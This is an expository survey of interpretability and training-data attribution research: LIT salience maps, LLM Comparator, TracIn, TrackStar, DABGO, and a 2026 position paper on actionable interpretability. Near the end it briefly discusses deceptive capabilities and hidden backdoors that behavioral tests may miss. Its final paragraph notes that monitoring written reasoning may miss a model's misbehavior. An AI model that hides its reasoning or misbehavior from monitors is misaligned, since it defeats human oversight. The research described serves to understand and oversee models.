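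The paper illustrates the tool with an imaginary developer whose prompt asks Gemma to recommend dishes from a menu. For a customer who likes cheese but can't eat eggs, the model's output on quiche Lorraine is "You might not like it, but it's worth trying." The developer selects this sentence, and one line from the prompt's worked examples stands out on the map. It is an analysis noting that onion soup contains onions, which that example's customer dislikes. The next line recommends the soup anyway, apparently because of a copying mistake. The developer corrects the recommendation, then adds a principle to the prompt asking for clear advice about dietary restrictions. The output changes to "Not suitable for you", and the new principle and the model's own analysis of the dish both score highly on the map.

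The map drew attention to the right example, but the developer found the mistake by reading the line below the highlighted one. The paper contains only case studies like this and does not measure whether developers find errors faster with the tool.

### What a salience map can show

Gradients measure the effect of very small changes, so they can miss the effect of deleting or replacing a whole word. Suppose a model is almost certain of its answer because of a single word. Slight changes to that word may hardly affect the output, so the word gets a low score even though removing it would reverse the answer.

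Tenney and colleagues acknowledge that most salience methods "do not causally predict model behavior" and present them as a guide to what is likely to matter. They cite mixed evidence on how well the methods work. In 2022, Jasmijn Bastings, a co-creator of LIT, and colleagues found that a method's performance depended on the model and the task, and they recommended GradNorm as a good default. A 2023 study by Andreas Madsen and colleagues found that GradNorm performed about as well as methods that need more computation. Both studies tested text classification, so they are weaker evidence about long prompts and generated answers.

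The tools let users quickly edit the input and run the model again. In one of the 2024 case studies, a model had set up a math problem with the right numbers but calculated the wrong result, and its salience map was spread evenly over the earlier answers in the prompt. The developer suspected that the calculation notes in the prompt were a distraction and removed them. The new map was concentrated on the relevant numbers, as the developer had hoped, but the model still calculated the wrong result, so anyone relying on the map alone might have thought the problem was solved.

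### Comparing two models with LLM Comparator

Developers also need to know whether a new version of a model is better than the old one. They can't simply mark answers to open-ended prompts right or wrong, and paying people to compare them is slow and expensive. Many teams therefore use another language model as a judge. Given a prompt and both answers, it outputs a score for which is better and by how much, with a short reason. Teams often repeat the comparison several times and average the scores, partly because the order of the answers can affect the result.

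When a judge compares two models' answers, the result may be a single number, such as a 56% win rate, which doesn't explain why one model won. For *LLM Comparator* (2024), Kahng, Tenney and colleagues talked informally with more than 20 people at their company and found that they did most of their analysis in spreadsheets, which are poorly suited to long texts. The tool shows individual answers next to charts that summarize them. Users can see which kinds of prompt each model does better on, which reasons the judge gives most often, and which phrases or features, such as bulleted lists, are more common in one model's answers.

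To group the judge's reasons, the tool has a language model shorten them into bullet points. Another model reads a sample and proposes themes, such as "is more concise". The tool then compares the representations of each bullet point and each theme, and assigns the bullet point to every theme that is similar enough. Users can add or remove themes and see how often the reasons in each theme favored either model.

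PAIR's *LLM Comparator* page compares Gemma 1.1 with Gemma 1.0 as an example. The judge preferred the newer model in most categories of prompt and mainly cited the amount of detail. The newer model also used more bulleted lists, and none of its answers began with "Sure", as many of the older model's had.

Within three months of its release to selected teams at Google, the tool had over 400 users, who had analyzed more than 1,000 comparisons. Kahng and colleagues also observed six employees who worked on products based on language models. In sessions of about 45 minutes, each employee had a short interview and tutorial, then explored one of their own recent comparisons while thinking aloud.

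Two participants began by reading individual answers. One hid the judge's scores and tried to predict them, and the other wanted to check the judge because it was not always right. This second participant noticed that their own model answered a coding question with code alone while the older model also explained it, then saw the same pattern in other coding prompts and in the judge's reasons. Three participants searched for faults they already knew about, such as answers containing "I'm sorry", which often signals a refusal. Another started from the charts, followed a theme about conciseness, and found some answers that were much too short.

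The study is good evidence that the tool supports several ways of working, but weaker evidence that people reach better conclusions with it, because all six participants worked at the company that made the tool, some had used earlier versions, and nobody repeated the task with a spreadsheet for comparison. The judge's reasons call for the same caution as a salience map, because a model generated them and the study did not test whether they match what determined the scores.

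### The tools since 2024

PAIR released LLM Comparator to the public in May 2024 and archived its code on February 12, 2026. Anyone can still read and copy the code, but PAIR no longer accepts changes to it. PAIR gives no reason on the project's page, where it still describes the tool as "under active development".

LIT remains open. PAIR has renamed it the Learning Interpretability Tool, and it now works with images and tables as well as text, according to PAIR's *Learning Interpretability Tool (LIT)* page. That page also describes the project as under active development, but LLM Comparator's page has the same wording even though PAIR archived that tool on February 12, 2026. PAIR's list of its code is better evidence because it records an update to LIT eight days later, on February 20.

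## Tracing training data and arguing for useful interpretability, 2022–2026

The LIT team searched for the source of "by former captain" but could find only training examples that resembled the error. From 2022 Tenney worked on training data attribution, which estimates how much each training example affected a model's output. Fact tracing applies it to factual statements. For example, if a model completes "Carleton College is located in the following country:" with "USA", researchers want to know which passages taught it that answer.

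The most direct test is to remove a passage, retrain the model and check whether the answer changes. Doing this for millions of passages would take far too much computation, so most methods estimate the effect from gradients.

### Estimating the effect of one example

A salience map uses the gradient with respect to the words in a prompt, while attribution methods calculate each text's gradient with respect to the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. A training step on a passage moves the parameters in the direction that makes the passage more probable. If the same movement also makes the answer more probable, the passage supports the answer.

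Suppose a model has only two parameters. A passage has the gradient (3, −4) and the answer has the gradient (2, −1). Multiplying the matching numbers and adding the results gives 3×2 + (−4)×(−1) = 10. In general,

fall in the answer's loss ≈ η × (passage gradient · answer gradient),

where η is the size of the training step and the dot stands for multiplying and adding. With a step size of 0.01, training on this passage would lower the answer's loss by about 0.1. A passage with the gradient (−1, 2) would score −4, so training on it would make the answer less probable.

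TracIn, a method from 2020, adds up these scores over copies of the model saved at different stages of training. Passages with unusually large gradients can dominate the results, so researchers often scale all gradients to the same length and compare only their directions.

### The 2022 benchmark

To test a tracing method, researchers need to know which examples taught the model a fact. In *Towards Tracing Factual Knowledge in Language Models Back to the Training Data*, Akyürek, Bolukbasi and colleagues (2022) created a case where they had a good idea of the answer. The team, which included Tenney, fine-tuned Google's mT5 model to fill in missing names in Wikipedia sentences labeled with the facts they state. They focused on facts the model got wrong before this training and right afterwards. A tracing method succeeded if it ranked sentences stating the fact above other sentences.

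For comparison they used BM25, a standard search formula that has no access to the model. It ranks texts by the words they share with a query and gives rare words more weight. The main measure was the mean reciprocal rank, which scores each query 1 if the highest-ranked correct sentence comes first, 1/2 if it comes second, and so on, then averages the scores.

BM25 scored 0.78, against at most 0.62 for TracIn, 0.64 for a method that compares the model's internal representations, and 0.68 for a combination of the two. The combination did about as well as BM25 at getting correct sentences into the top ten, but the test favored the attribution methods. Scoring every sentence would have taken too long, so each method ranked a small set of candidates that always included the correct ones.

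Akyürek and colleagues suspected two causes. The queries and the correct sentences often shared words, which helps BM25, and mT5 had already been trained on Wikipedia. When a model has nearly learned a fact, more training on it produces only a small gradient, which leaves little to detect. They called this problem saturation. They therefore built another test from invented facts about entities with names such as "entity-4", which could also appear as "IV-entity". TracIn scored a perfect 1.00 on it and BM25 scored 0.88. Gradient methods can trace facts that are new to the model, but in ordinary training text a fact may recur many times, and the model may have learned it long before training on a given passage.

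### Simulating training runs

TracIn also treats influence as additive, so it can't account for a passage that has little effect because the model already learned the same thing from an earlier one. *Simfluence* (Guu, Webson and colleagues, including Pavlick and Tenney, 2023) replaced the single score with a simulation of the whole training run. The simulator predicts the loss on a test example after each step from the previous loss, using L(t) = α·L(t−1) + β, where α and β depend on the training examples in that step. If two redundant examples each have an α of 0.5 and a β of 0, they reduce a loss of 100 to 50 and then to 25, so whichever comes second removes half as much as the first. The researchers fitted the simulator to 20 real fine-tuning runs and tested it on ten new ones. When the task was to choose the more plausible of two sentences, the simulator's ranking of the final losses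 correlated with the real ranking at 0.89, compared with 0.79 for a purely additive simulator and 0.47 for TracIn's gradient estimates. In other set-ups the correlation fell as low as 0.38. The method also needs repeated training runs, which makes it impractical for a large model's pretraining.

### Searching a whole pretraining collection

Language models acquire much of their knowledge in pretraining, but earlier studies that traced the outputs of models with billions of parameters to their training text had searched only a small part of that text, for fewer than 100 outputs. *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues, 2024) searched the entire pretraining text for thousands of outputs. Tyler Chang, a student researcher at Google, led the work, which appeared at ICLR in 2025 with Tenney as last author. The team trained a model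 with 8 billion parameters on C4, a collection of English web text with 365 million passages and 160 billion tokens.

Their method, TrackStar, compares the gradient of each passage with the gradient of the answer, after several corrections. It divides each number in a gradient by the typical size for that parameter, so that a few parameters with large gradients don't dominate the result. It then compresses the gradient to 65,536 numbers by a random projection, which roughly preserves how similar any two gradients are. Even compressed, the gradients for C4 take up 87 terabytes. TrackStar also gives less weight to whatever the queries have in common. Otherwise a passage might score highly just because it resembles the phrase "is located in the following country". Finally, it scales all the gradients to the same length.

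The team tested TrackStar on 5,415 facts, measuring both attribution and influence. For attribution, they measured how highly a method ranked passages that state the fact. On C4 they used another language model to judge whether a passage stated the fact, and a manual check found error rates of 11% to 13%. For influence, they trained the finished model for one extra step on a retrieved passage and recorded how much the probability of the correct answer rose. They averaged this over the top ten passages for each fact.

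| Method | Wikipedia sentences: mean reciprocal rank | Wikipedia sentences: rise in probability | All of C4: mean reciprocal rank | All of C4: rise in probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0.592 | 0.41% | 0.687 | 0.83% |
| Gecko, which compares texts by meaning | 0.620 | 0.31% | 0.636 | 0.54% |
| TRAK, an earlier gradient method | 0.001 | −0.02% | not run | not run |
| TrackStar | 0.365 | 0.90% | 0.338 | 2.11% |

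BM25 and Gecko were much better than TrackStar at finding passages that state a fact, but the passages TrackStar found had more effect on the model. For 51.5% of the facts, TrackStar still ranked at least one passage stating the fact in its top ten out of 365 million.

Small tests can overstate how well a method works at scale. Chang and colleagues found that TRAK scored 0.401 when it had to reject only 300 wrong sentences for each fact, but 0.001 when tested against all 19.6 million Wikipedia sentences. Much of the difference between TRAK and TrackStar came from scaling gradients to the same size, because long, irrelevant passages often have large gradients.

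### Why influential passages may not state the fact

Among the Wikipedia sentences, those labeled as stating the fact raised the answer's probability by only 0.52%, while those TrackStar chose raised it by 0.90%. One explanation is that a model can give the right answer without having learned the specific fact. For example, the model correctly answered that Alemayehu Shumye died in Addis Ababa, but the top passage was about a professor with the first name Alemayehu. The model may have associated the name with Ethiopia and guessed the capital. For a question about a Dutch speaker's native language, the top passage gave the person's birthplace as Amsterdam, which supports the answer without stating it.

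Passages can also make an answer more likely in general. About 62% of the passages TrackStar retrieved contained at least part of the answer, and some just repeated it many times. Passages stating a fact were less common among the results for the most frequent facts. Saturation may explain this, since the model probably learned those facts early. Other results were noise, such as the top passage for Cadillac's origin in Detroit, which advertised a podcast about comics and games.

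The team also traced 1,592 of the model's answers that were scored as wrong. For 28.5% of them, TrackStar found a passage that supported the answer, often because the answer was also correct. For instance, the model called Ricky Gervais an actor, but the dataset expected "comedian". More often, the retrieved passage matched only part of the question or answer, which suggests that the model was often guessing from partial information.

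As models got larger and were trained for longer, TrackStar gave higher ranks to passages that state the fact being traced. Chang and colleagues took this as a sign that more capable models rely more on such passages.

The influence results call for some caution because the test measures the effect of one training step on a passage, which is exactly what gradient methods are designed to estimate. It also measures how a passage would affect the finished model, which may differ from its effect during training. Removing passages and retraining would be better evidence, but would have taken too much compute at this scale.

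### A conflicting result from smaller models

Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*, did retrain models, though on a small scale. Their method, DABGO, works in the opposite direction from TrackStar. It starts with a sentence the model generated and trains two copies of the model for ten steps each, one to make the sentence more probable and the other to make it less probable. It then treats the training passages whose loss differs most between the two copies as the most influential.

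They tested DABGO on two small models, one trained on 230 million tokens of Wikipedia and the other on 2 million tokens of literature. They measured the relative change, up or down, in a generated sentence's probability after one training step on the retrieved passages. With ten Wikipedia passages, the change was 77.7% for DABGO, 57.0% for BM25 and 8.9% for TrackStar, compared with 8.8% for randomly chosen passages.

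TrackStar did strikingly badly in this comparison, which left out its correction for what queries have in common. That omission probably doesn't fully explain the result, because in Chang and colleagues' Wikipedia test TrackStar's rise in probability was still 0.87% without the part of the correction based on the queries. The comparison also used far smaller models and whole sentences instead of short answers as outputs, and its measure counted falls in probability as well as rises.

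When Berdoz and colleagues removed up to 100 passages and retrained the literature model, removing the ones DABGO chose increased the loss most. This is the right kind of test, but it covered only four generated texts. DABGO would also need a lot of computation on a collection like C4, because it has to run both altered models over all the training text for every new output. TrackStar computes its compressed gradients for the passages once and can reuse them. Neither study therefore shows which method would work best for a large model that writes long answers.

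### The case for actionable interpretability

Better attribution is useful only if somebody can do something with the result. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (Orgad, Barez and colleagues, 2026) argues that researchers should judge interpretability work partly by this standard. Tenney wrote the position paper with 11 co-authors, and it appeared at ICML, a machine learning conference.

They call work actionable if its findings about a model guide decisions that people would not otherwise have made and that serve a goal outside interpretability research. For example, an engineer might use the findings to remove harmful training data, or a doctor might use them to decide when to overrule a model.

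They describe actionability as a matter of degree, with two dimensions. Concreteness is how precisely the work specifies an action, from a remark that a finding "could inform safety research" at the low end to exact instructions at the high end. Validation is how good the evidence is that the action helps. One of their examples of work high on both is a study that extracted new chess concepts from the AlphaZero program and taught them to grandmasters.

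In another example, from training data attribution, robotics researchers used influence scores to find training demonstrations that made a robot perform worse, and got state-of-the-art results with 33% of the original data. TrackStar is less well validated by this standard, because Chang and colleagues suggest using it to debug models but did not correct a model's training data and show that its answers improved.

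Orgad and colleagues identify several barriers to useful work:

- **Incentives.** Researchers can publish a new method without showing that it has a use, while reviewers may dismiss applications as "merely engineering".
- **Weak tests.** Many studies use small models and simple tasks, or compare interpretability methods only with each other. When a benchmark called AxBench included ordinary alternatives, prompting and fine-tuning often controlled a model's behavior better.
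- **Difficulty of use.** Most methods require access to a model's internals, which companies often keep private, and expertise that outsiders lack. On expertise they cite the 2023 study of practitioners that Tenney co-wrote.

They also report that 21.8% of submissions to a 2025 ICML workshop on actionable interpretability were flagged by at least one reviewer as insufficiently actionable. The figure is a poor guide to the field, because one reviewer's objection was enough to count and the workshop attracted people already interested in the subject.

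Their strongest claim is that alignment, or making AI systems behave as people intend, "cannot be fully established without interpretability". They argue that alignment depends on what a model is optimizing for, and that tests of its behavior may miss a deceptive capability or a hidden backdoor. This is a reasonable argument that behavioral tests are not enough, but it doesn't show that interpretability can detect what those tests miss. They acknowledge that verifying the absence of dangerous mechanisms is largely unsolved, even for models whose internals are public.

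They call exploratory work "imperative to drive the field forward", even when it has no immediate use, and point out that early studies of how models store information led others to develop methods for editing it. They also argue that better performance and usefulness to people are worthwhile goals alongside safety.

These are the 12 authors' joint views. Tenney does not appear to have published an individual essay, talk or interview on AI risk, governance or the purpose of interpretability. The position paper, from May 2026, is the latest dated record of Tenney's affiliation, Google DeepMind.

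### Replies and changes of direction elsewhere

In *Interpretability research already has a framework for actionability. It's called decision theory*, the computer scientist Jessica Hullman agrees that interpretability should help with real tasks but finds the proposed criteria too loose. To interpret a test, researchers need to specify what is uncertain, which actions are available, what information people receive and how their choices are scored.

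An auditor might have to decide whether a model was trained on toxic comments. If half the models were, guessing gets 50% right. Hullman recommends calculating how well an ideal reasoner could do with the information provided. If that reasoner would get only 52% right, the task is a poor test, because even a perfect explanation could hardly improve the auditor's performance. Researchers should also tell participants how they will be scored, since people trying to avoid false alarms may look incompetent if the researchers count only overall accuracy.

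Hullman argues that an explanation can't raise the ideal reasoner's score, because it only presents information already implicit in the model's inputs and outputs. It is useful because it helps real people get closer to that score. This makes sense for explanations of individual predictions, but it fits less well with the position paper's concern about backdoors, because an auditor who has seen only harmless outputs might learn something new from the model's internals.

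Hullman makes the same criticism of a statement by Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team, a separate group that studies the computations inside models. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) announced that the team had moved away from trying to fully reverse-engineer neural networks. It would instead work on problems that matter for the safe arrival of artificial general intelligence, and measure progress with "proxy tasks" that give objective feedback. They regretted spending much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, which break a model's representations into simpler features, without testing early enough whether the features were useful. Tenney was not one of the paper's eight authors.

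Both groups want researchers to compare their methods with simple alternatives, but the DeepMind team has a narrower goal than the position paper's and puts more limits on exploratory work. In a summary of the statement, the team recommends setting a time limit on such projects and checking the results against a proxy task.

Anthropic's interpretability team has made a similar change. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) wrote on December 3 that the team had shifted substantially from a long-term effort to understand models fully toward research likely to help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months. The team still does basic science. One reason for the change is that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so monitoring only what a model writes may miss more of its misbehavior.
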